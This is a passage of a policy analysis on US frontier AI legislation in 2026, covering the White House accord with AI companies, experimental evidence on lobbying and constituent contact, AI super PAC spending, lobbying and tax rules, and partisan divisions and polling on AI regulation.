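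The bargaining will change again in January. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that before the midterms Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella suggests that he may have to reconsider, since AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties agree. A veto threat gives sponsors a reason to compromise only if a change to the bill, such as removing its liability clause, would avert the veto. If Trump still plans to veto everything, Democrats may prefer to send him a strict bill and campaign on the veto in 2028. Advocates who would rather have a law should press the sponsors to find out, privately and early, which provisions Trump objects to.

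### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Each company remains responsible for its own technology, and nobody can fine a company that violates the accord.

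The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and on December 3 it agreed on dates with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

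The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check, which the companies write themselves. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Critics fear the accord will substitute for a law. On the day of the signing, Speaker Johnson praised the companies' principles and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In the Senate, Schatz asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves instead of maximizing their share price. He was arguing for Warner's AI Safety Board bill, which Cruz blocked that day. Under the bill, a government board would have set enforceable standards and seen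 new models at least 45 days before release.

The accord could also serve as a first draft of a law. It states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start." Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to turn some of them into law later. SB 53 set a precedent by making voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. A company that already pays an auditor also has less reason to fight a law requiring one, and may want its competitors to have to pay for one too.

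So far there is little evidence that the accord has displaced legislation. It can't have caused the Senate talks to stall, because Everett and Gold reported the stall hours before the signing. Cruz objected to Warner's bill mainly because it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and left state laws in place. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley used a Senate hearing the day after the signing to call for new regulation, including liability for attacks by AI agents. The SAFE AI Act followed within two months. Johnson could point to the accord when reporters asked about legislation, but he had opposed regulating the companies before it existed.

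The effect of Trump's accord will be easier to judge in early 2027, when the deadlines have passed and Democrats run the committees. The committees can then ask each of the six companies whom it hired, whether the findings will be public, and what the auditor may see, including models in internal use. Vague answers would strengthen the case for a statute. If the answers are good, they would give drafters tested wording for an audit requirement, and sponsors could tell Trump that they were only writing his accord into law.

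## What changes legislators' minds: evidence on lobbying, constituents and campaign money

Lobbyists, constituents and donors all try to influence legislators' votes, but it is hard to tell which of them succeed, because they choose whom to approach. Suppose a safety group visits 20 legislators who already lean its way, and 18 of them vote for its bill, compared with 30 of the other 80. The visits would look very effective even if all 18 would have voted yes anyway.

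Researchers can avoid this problem by picking at random which legislators hear from a campaign. The legislators who are contacted should then be similar in other respects to those who aren't, so a large difference in how they vote probably comes from the campaign. Few such experiments exist, and most involve state bills that attracted little attention.

### Messages from constituents

In New Hampshire, a coalition for smoke-free workplaces let political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly choose which legislators its supporters would email. The sample was 120 of the state's 424 legislators, according to Magee (2020) in *Experiments in Advocacy*. Bergan reports in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

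The result is hard to believe because each legislator received only about three emails, although a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents and may hear from very few of them about any bill. The estimate is also imprecise. If half the sample got emails and about half would have voted yes anyway, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

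Bergan and Richard Cole then ran a similar test in Michigan, with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill. They assigned all 148 state legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. But 65 calls worked no better than 22. On an obscure bill, a few calls may be enough to show a legislator that some constituents care.

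People who call or write tend to have strong opinions, so they can mislead a legislator about what the whole district thinks. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans, about 150 per state House district, on the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session and sent the district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. An unfavorable poll can therefore lose votes, so an advocacy group that tries this should be fairly sure of the result beforehand.

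A later reanalysis by Coppock concluded that the effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators had passed the results on to colleagues with similar views. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error in his work.

The New Mexico result suggests that legislators often don't know what their voters want, and there is direct evidence of this in Congress. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional aides to estimate constituents' support for five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. The aides were often badly wrong. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made less accurate estimates, and aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with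 them. Only a small share of those contacted took part, so the exact size of the errors is uncertain.

Many legislators show little interest in correcting such mistakes. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. He and Ethan Porter later reported that only 11 percent of 2,346 legislators opened a free online summary of their constituents' views, and that those who did were no better at estimating those views. The New Mexico legislators may have paid more attention because the results they received concerned a vote they were about to cast. A district poll on AI is therefore probably more useful a week before a committee vote than at the start of a session.

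### Briefings from staff and from lobbyists

Advocates for AI safety bills often have technical knowledge that legislators lack. Adam Zelizer tested how much such knowledge matters in *How Responsive are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). A staffer for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in a southern state briefed 76 legislators in person, each on four bills chosen at random from sixteen. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others.

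One of the sixteen bills had a serious drafting error, which the staffer explained. Legislators who heard about it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even after the sponsor had corrected the mistake. So the briefings gave legislators reasons to vote for or against a bill, rather than simply reminding them that it existed.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues that legislators also take cues from one another. In his experiments, sharing an office with someone who had attended a briefing was nearly 80 percent as effective as attending one.

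Lobbyists did much worse with the same kind of material. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments in two states. One took place in the same southern legislature and covered 81 members and sixteen more veterans' bills. A caucus staffer briefed some members, and a disabled veteran who lobbied for such bills gave others the same information. The staffer raised support by about 4 points. The veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list but had no detectable effect.

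The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators at a time about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Adding a research report to the request made no difference. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had contacted them. Sending a report two years in a row didn't help either. Of the legislators who got one both years, 1.2 percent supported the programs publicly, compared with 2.4 percent of those who never got one.

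The most obvious explanation is that legislators trusted the staffer because he had no agenda. But the experiment used only one staffer and one veteran, so their personalities could also explain the difference. Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments with slightly different results. In Yan's study (2020), calls from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, while calls from constituents may have had some. Christian Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying a legislator's staff increased the legislator's public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

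None of this evidence rules out lobbying having a large effect on a committee chair or on the wording of a definition. In the northern experiments, the lobbyists insisted on approaching party leaders instead of leaving that to chance, so the researchers excluded those leaders, and in one case key committee leaders too. The experiments therefore measure lobbying's effect on ordinary members, who usually can't stop a bill or get it scheduled. They also began after the bills were written.

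### What donors get

CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted more representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it emailed 191 House offices, all from one party, asking each to meet with about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It told the rest that the visitors were "concerned constituents."

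Kalla and Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that 12.5 percent of the groups identified as donors met the representative or the chief of staff (about eight of 64 offices), compared with 2.4 percent of those identified as constituents (about three of 127). Slightly more than half of the offices agreed to a meeting in both cases, so identifying attendees as donors led to meetings with more senior people but not to more meetings overall.

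The visitors hadn't necessarily donated to that representative, and nothing in the emails implied they had. Offices may have hoped for a future donation or taken the label as a sign that the group was serious. Earlier laboratory studies, which Magee summarizes, found that congressional staff filling in mock schedules favored constituents and gave no clear advantage to representatives of political action committees. Those staff knew researchers would see their answers, so the real requests are probably better evidence.

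A meeting does not guarantee a vote. Only nine House members cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, the share was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say their results provide little evidence on whether donations affect legislation.

### Buying votes or helping allies

One account of lobbying treats it as an exchange in which a group gives money, or threatens to give it to an opponent, and the legislator votes differently in return. An explicit deal would be bribery, so the understanding is normally tacit. If lobbying mostly worked this way, groups would concentrate on undecided legislators, such as a senator who could cast the deciding sixtieth vote, and would spend little on firm allies.

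Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation, describing lobbying as a "matching grant" of information, political intelligence and labor to carefully chosen legislators. In this account, lobbying makes it easier for legislators to pursue the goals they already have but doesn't change those goals.

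Suppose a senator wants to require safety tests for models that companies use internally, and her aide has four hours a week for AI. If a good amendment takes 40 hours of work, the aide needs ten weeks, and the markup will be over by then. A safety group that supplies draft wording, answers to likely objections and a list of undecided members might cut the aide's share to eight hours, or two weeks. The senator then offers an amendment she would otherwise have abandoned. A senator who opposed the requirement wouldn't use the same package, because she wouldn't want her aide to spend even eight hours on the amendment.

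The subsidy account fits the null results of Camp and colleagues fairly well, since their lobbyists were trying to win public endorsements for existing proposals. It also fits Anthropic's section-by-section letter, which gave California staff text they could turn into amendments. Money can still do harm under this account, because a company with 30 policy experts can help its allies far more than a charity with two. Laws can therefore move toward the company's position without any legislator changing her mind.

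It is hard to rule out that donations buy votes. Groups give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes donations look more powerful than they are. But groups may also give to reluctant legislators, which would hide any effect. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of campaign finance research that found more than 75 percent of the work was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. About 60 percent of the issues saw no policy change. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

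Money can still affect the outcome. Each side of an issue usually included both rich and poor groups, so the sides' resources partly canceled out. If two companies each spend $10 million on opposite sides, neither may gain an advantage, but either might well have lost if it had spent nothing. The more reliable finding is that defenders of current policy usually win, as expected with so many veto points. That advantage should now help protect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

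### How far the experiments apply to AI bills

AI now matters to more voters and party leaders than New Hampshire's workplace smoking bill did. A legislator has probably already heard about a prominent bill from her party, the press and several lobbyists, so she learns less from another phone call. In a survey study whose abstract is reproduced in National Affairs, the number of messages had no effect on how state legislators responded to prominent issues, and a negative effect on obscure ones. The study's explanation is that mass campaigns are now so easy to organize that legislators care more about whether they trust the sender.

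The survey's finding conflicts with Bergan's results on obscure bills. Bergan compared some contact with none and observed real votes, while the survey compared larger and smaller campaigns and recorded what legislators said they would do. The real votes deserve more weight, but even in Michigan extra calls didn't help. A hundred identical emails about a frontier AI bill may well accomplish less than five emails from people who can explain why the bill matters in the district.

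It is also untested how these results scale to Congress. A US House member represents about 760,000 people, roughly 250 times as many as a New Hampshire representative, so three emails in New Hampshire would correspond to about 750 in Congress if the attention each email receives falls in proportion to the number of constituents. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that applies these experiments to AI safety campaigns, estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The essay acknowledges that the underlying evidence comes from one bill in each of two states.

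Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the estimate assumes that the bill gets a vote. The House Science Committee's ten AI bills apparently had enough support to pass but never came up for a vote. More messages to ordinary members wouldn't necessarily have helped. It would make more sense to organize constituents of the committee chair or majority leader, and to ask that leader to schedule a vote rather than to vote yes. No experiment has tested that either, because there are too few leaders for a randomized trial.

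### What the AI record adds

OpenSecrets counted 458 organizations that lobbied Congress on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Most were not AI developers. Hospitals, banks, universities and film studios all have a stake in AI policy, but many of them have no interest in supporting or opposing frontier safety rules.

Developers' spending has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though much of it went to subjects other than AI. Safety groups generally have much smaller budgets. Politico reported that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of 2023.

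These totals are a poor guide to influence. An organization that reports lobbying on AI doesn't have to disclose whether it wanted a stricter law or a weaker one, and Anthropic has lobbied for some safety requirements and against others. The totals also leave out research, advertising and campaign spending, which can be far larger.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports one of the few experiments on AI policy messages. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators. Some messages told a story about a person harmed by AI, others gave expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. Stories and expert information both led more legislators to engage with the material, and were about equally effective. But the study measured engagement through actions like clicking a link or signing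 up for a webinar, which are much smaller steps than sponsoring a bill, and the messages weren't about catastrophic risk.

The evidence on extinction warnings is weaker. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has briefed many British legislators in person, and more than 100 had endorsed its call for binding rules by December 2025. This shows that politicians will sign a statement on the subject, but not whether the briefings changed their minds. There was no comparison group, and legislators who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline.

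A state caucus could feasibly run a better test. It could have its own staff brief randomly chosen members on an AI incident-reporting bill, have a company lobbyist and a safety advocate brief others, and then compare cosponsorship rates. Until someone does this, advocates have some reason to give their best technical material to legislative staff and let the staff present it.

### The super PACs in 2026

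A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI companies and their investors funded two rival networks of super PACs for the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future formed in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. On the other side, the former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to back candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026. Carson also leads ARI, which lobbies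 for AI safety rules.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. By mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups with some Anthropic funding had spent more than $10 million for him, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who invests in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher.

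The two networks spent $21.3 million on that one race, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of campaign filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The $21.3 million is more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

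The result does not prove that sponsoring an AI safety bill can end a career, because Bores had at least as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher had the support of the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Nobody can say whether Bores would have won if neither network had spent money. The attacks also made him nationally known, and he told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

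The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. The candidates it spent the most on did badly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in seeing them that way.

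Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million between them, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White explains that the groups' many wins are misleading because they include races their candidates were bound to win. A group that wins 30 safe seats but loses four of five close races can still advertise a win rate of 89 percent.

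The losses are also weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Republicans lost close races all over the country in November, including many in which AI groups spent nothing. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races, but voters who oppose a data center don't necessarily support safety tests. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing the losing candidates with similar ones who didn't receive it.

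Election results may be the wrong measure of the super PAC's influence. Bores warned during the campaign that its spending would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. If a state senator decides not to introduce a bill because she fears $7 million in attack ads, the super PAC has succeeded without spending anything in her district, and no election result will show it. The spending didn't deter everyone. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, put her name to the SAFE AI Act two weeks after the election, but there is no count of the members who considered doing the same and decided against it.

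### What the law allows

A citizen who calls her senator doesn't need to register. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organization generally has to register once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist here means someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time for that client on lobbying. Quarterly reports list the subjects, the money and whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but not which members they met. Congress's gift rules also generally prevent lobbyists from buying staff a meal, so the dinners that worked in the study by Grose and colleagues would usually be prohibited in Washington.

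Federal lobbying law doesn't require groups to report campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators, but some state laws do. The Institute for Justice's *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2015) argues that many state laws define lobbying so broadly that they discourage ordinary people from taking part. That concern is reasonable for a small parents' group, but less so for a company that pays for thousands of form emails. An organizer should check the state's rules before starting a campaign.

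Tax law matters more to most safety groups, because it limits what they can do with donations.

| Type of group | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, under section 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts; names usually private |
| Social welfare group, under section 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Cannot deduct gifts; names usually private |
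| Super PAC | Not its normal purpose | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | Cannot deduct gifts; names public |

A charity can't make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, and that phrase is so vague that many charities avoid lobbying. Most can instead choose a numerical limit on their lobbying spending: 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in all. A charity that spends $2 million could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. It could use at most a quarter of that, $62,500, to ask the public to contact legislators about a bill. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count against these limits.

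Much useful work doesn't count as lobbying under these rules. A charity can explain to a senator's staff how developers test models for dangerous abilities, as long as it doesn't take a position on specific legislation. It can also answer a committee's written request for technical advice on a bill. To do more, groups often create a sister organization, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund, and keep its accounts separate.

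Super PAC disclosure rules work less well than the table suggests, because a donor can be a company that does not disclose who funded it. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violated federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

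## Why laws need both parties, and where the parties divide on AI

Even a party that controls both chambers of Congress seldom gets what it wants by itself. In research that led to *The Limits of Party*, James Curry and Frances Lee used leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for leaders to identify 254 policy priorities of House and Senate majorities from 1985 to 2016. The majority got most of what it wanted on 50 of these, some on 80 and nothing on 124.

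In just ten cases, the majority got most of what it wanted with most of the other party opposed and none of that party's top leaders in support. Nine of the ten, including the Affordable Care Act, passed while one party held both chambers and the White House. The tenth was a budgeting rule that didn't need a president's signature. Democrats will control Congress in 2027 under a Republican president, and no majority in that position won a law this way in those 32 years.

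Many of the other party's votes weren't needed to pass new laws. The majority party supplied enough votes on its own for about 85 percent of them in the House and about two thirds in the Senate. For an AI bill, the other party's votes will therefore matter most in the Senate.

Frances Lee (2026), in *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy*, finds that Republicans enacted more of their party's priorities in the first six months of 2025 than in all of 2017 and 2018. Most of them were in one enormous budget bill, which passed without a single Democratic vote, according to Roll Call (2026). Republicans could pass it alone because they used reconciliation, which isn't available for AI safety rules.

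### Whether cosponsors from the other party help

Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, studied members of Congress from 1973 to 2016. They scored each member on how far her bills advanced, with 1.0 as the average, and calculated the share of cosponsors from the other party, averaged across her bills. For example, a Republican with two Democrats among five cosponsors on one bill and two among three on another has a share of about 53 percent, the average of 40 and 67 percent.

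An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 19 percentage points, was associated with a score 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, a difference of 6 to 8 percent for an average legislator. Chairing a committee was associated with a score 2.77 higher in the House, about 33 times as much.

The benefit peaked when about half of a member's cosponsors came from the other party, and most members were well below that. In the House, members one standard deviation below the average share scored 22 percent lower than those at the average, while members one standard deviation above it scored only 8 percent higher. Avoiding a one-party bill therefore matters more to a sponsor than making a bill unusually bipartisan.

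These figures may overstate what a cosponsor contributes. In the House, the estimated effect falls by more than half once the researchers account for seniority, majority status, committee chairs and similar advantages, and there may be others they couldn't measure. They compare each member with herself over time, which accounts for lasting differences such as charm or skill but not for changes in what she proposes. A bill that renews a popular program may attract cosponsors from both parties and pass easily even if those cosponsors do nothing. Cosponsors can also sign on after a bill starts moving, so its progress may attract the other party's support rather than result from it.

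On the other hand, the pattern holds for major laws as well as minor ones such as post office namings, and it persisted as the parties moved further apart. The benefit is probably real but small. If an 8 percent improvement applied directly to a bill with a 4 percent chance of becoming law, the chance would rise to 4.3 percent.

Harbridge-Yong pointed out another limit to Vanderbilt University (2023): some legislators, particularly conservatives who want smaller government, may benefit when Congress does nothing. A sponsor can't win these legislators over by showing them that a bipartisan AI bill is more likely to pass.

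### Republicans who agree about AI companies but not about laws

Trump and Speaker Johnson lead the Republicans who want as little regulation as possible. On September 13, 2026, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the safety warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Johnson said the same day that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution," but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand. According to Roll Call, he told reporters two days later that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Cruz also prefers light regulation, though he is willing to write some federal rules.

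Populists such as Hawley distrust the technology companies. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes his campaign against AI as exposing a split in the Republican Party. But Hawley has been careful not to present his testing bill as an attack on Trump. He told Roll Call it was good that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it." That lets other Republicans support the bill without saying the president was wrong.

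Suspicion of the companies doesn't always lead to support for regulation. Basu reports that some of Trump's allies see the safety warnings as a ploy by the largest developers to get favorable rules. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, similarly said that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). An endorsement from Anthropic might therefore help a bill with one Republican and hurt it with another.

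China hawks such as Jim Banks want to keep advanced chips out of China, so they can agree with Johnson that the United States must stay ahead and still vote to restrict American companies' sales. But they may think testing requirements would slow the United States down, unless sponsors can show that the tests also protect model weights from theft.

Some conservatives focus on protecting children. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and 2026 Republican Senate nominee, called for limits on how chatbots interact with minors but took no position on the dangers of frontier models, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Marsha Blackburn also refused to accept a ban on state laws largely because she wanted to protect children. Other Republicans, including Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Ron DeSantis, defend the states'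 authority to regulate AI. They can be strong allies against a federal limit on state laws without wanting a strict federal law.

A legislator can belong to several of these groups. Hawley is a populist who also opposes overriding state laws, and Cruz sponsors a child-safety bill but blocked the AI Safety Board. Advocates should find out which argument each Republican has used before, rather than prepare one message for the whole party.

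It is hard to judge how many Republicans openly disagree with Trump on AI. In September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is about 5 percent of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, though the reporters presumably didn't ask everyone. Lawmakers who take the risks seriously also won't necessarily vote for a bill.

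### Democrats who want to act but not on the same bill

The Democrats most worried about catastrophe disagree over how far to go. Basu reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan compares AI to nuclear power, another dangerous technology that the country learned to limit.

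Lieu, Beyer and Whitesides prefer tests, reports and emergency powers. Whitesides told Newsweek it was a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. He and Beyer are starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the Kill Switch Act.

Other Democrats are more concerned with workers and consumers. James Talarico, Paxton's Democratic opponent in Texas, built his AI platform mainly around job losses and chip exports. Cantwell wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and said in September that colleagues should stop saying "the industry can do what it wants." These Democrats may well support a frontier safety bill, but other AI bills also take up their time. The labor-market clause in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives them a reason to make time for that one.

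Democrats who emphasize growth worry that rules will hurt smaller companies. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia is founding an Innovators Caucus with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, to involve small AI businesses in writing a federal framework, according to Solender. Rules that apply only above a revenue or computing threshold would probably satisfy many of these Democrats, but a general pause would not.

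These differences affect how many Republicans a sponsor needs. With all 56 Senate Democrats behind a bill, four Republicans are enough for cloture. If six Democrats oppose a pause, the sponsor needs ten Republicans, and there is little sign that ten would vote for one. If six other Democrats oppose a bill because its tests are weak and optional, she also needs ten Republicans, but they might be easier to find.

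Sponsors can also combine the two parties' demands, so that each party gets a priority it couldn't have passed by itself. Curry and Lee call this a bipartisan logroll in an article for the Niskanen Center. For example, an AI bill could pair incident reports with stricter controls on chip smuggling.

### What voters tell pollsters

In late 2026, 91 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

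The two parties' voters differ fairly little on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, offered a choice between safety and innovation. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, reports a Gallup survey from a year earlier that mentioned a downside.

| Poll and question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*: "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Answered safety | 76% | 80% | 73% |
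| Same question: answered innovation | 12% | 10% | 18% |
| *Trump and AI*: approve of Trump's "handling of AI policy" | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| Gallup, 2025: government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |

With perhaps 350 respondents from each party, the seven-point gap on safety could be due to chance. The split over Trump is far too large to be due to chance. But only 40 percent of Republicans approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure, while 77 percent approved of his performance as president.

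Small changes in a poll question can change the results a lot. In this poll, 52 percent of voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. An AP-NORC poll that fall found 67 percent disapproval among all adults (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Part of the gap probably comes from the 29 percent of likely voters who chose "not sure."

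### Why support for "guardrails" does not settle a vote

Almost any policy could count as a guardrail. Someone who wants companies to test their own models and someone who wants to imprison people for building superintelligence could both answer yes to Quinnipiac's question. A senator who votes against the SAFE AI Act can truthfully say she favors guardrails, perhaps the voluntary ones in the White House accord.

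More specific poll questions help, but the results also depend on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. But the institute described the no-regulation option as placing all responsibility on users, which few people would choose. Required review beat voluntary review by only 65 to 22. That result is more useful to a bill's sponsor because the question was closer to the choice that divided Senate negotiators.

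Polls offer little evidence for the common objection that support would collapse if pollsters mentioned the costs. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of Republicans wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters chose stricter rules rather than keeping the lead over China, though Republicans were less favorable. Legislators face other trade-offs, such as whether to accept liability for developers or give up stronger state laws, and they can't learn from a general question about safety what voters would accept.

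Voters also weigh AI against other issues. Suppose 80 percent of a Republican senator's primary voters want AI testing, but only 2 percent would vote against her for opposing it, while 5 percent would vote against her for defying Trump by supporting it. Supporting testing would then lose her a net three points. Lee reports that Republicans who opposed Trump on prominent issues between 2017 and 2025 were more likely than others to face primary challengers and lose. This risk helps explain why Republican legislators are closer to Trump on AI than their voters are, though his influence may fade as his term ends.

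There is some evidence that AI affected votes in November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters could also call several other issues major.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Concern about AI has grown, and people in both parties share it. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). By March 2026, the share had risen to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports another survey from early 2026, in which majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the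 government had done too little to regulate AI.

Trust in the regulators is more partisan. Democrats used to be more confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI, but the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found the reverse in February 2026. The most likely reason is that Trump now runs the government. If so, the parties could switch again after 2028, which is another reason to put the main duties in the statute.

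It is unclear whether either party benefits politically from AI. The AP-NORC poll found few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published nine days earlier, polling analyst Tim Malloy said independents were siding with Democrats on AI, among other issues. If Democrats conclude they are winning on AI, some may prefer to campaign on it in 2028 instead of sharing credit for a law.

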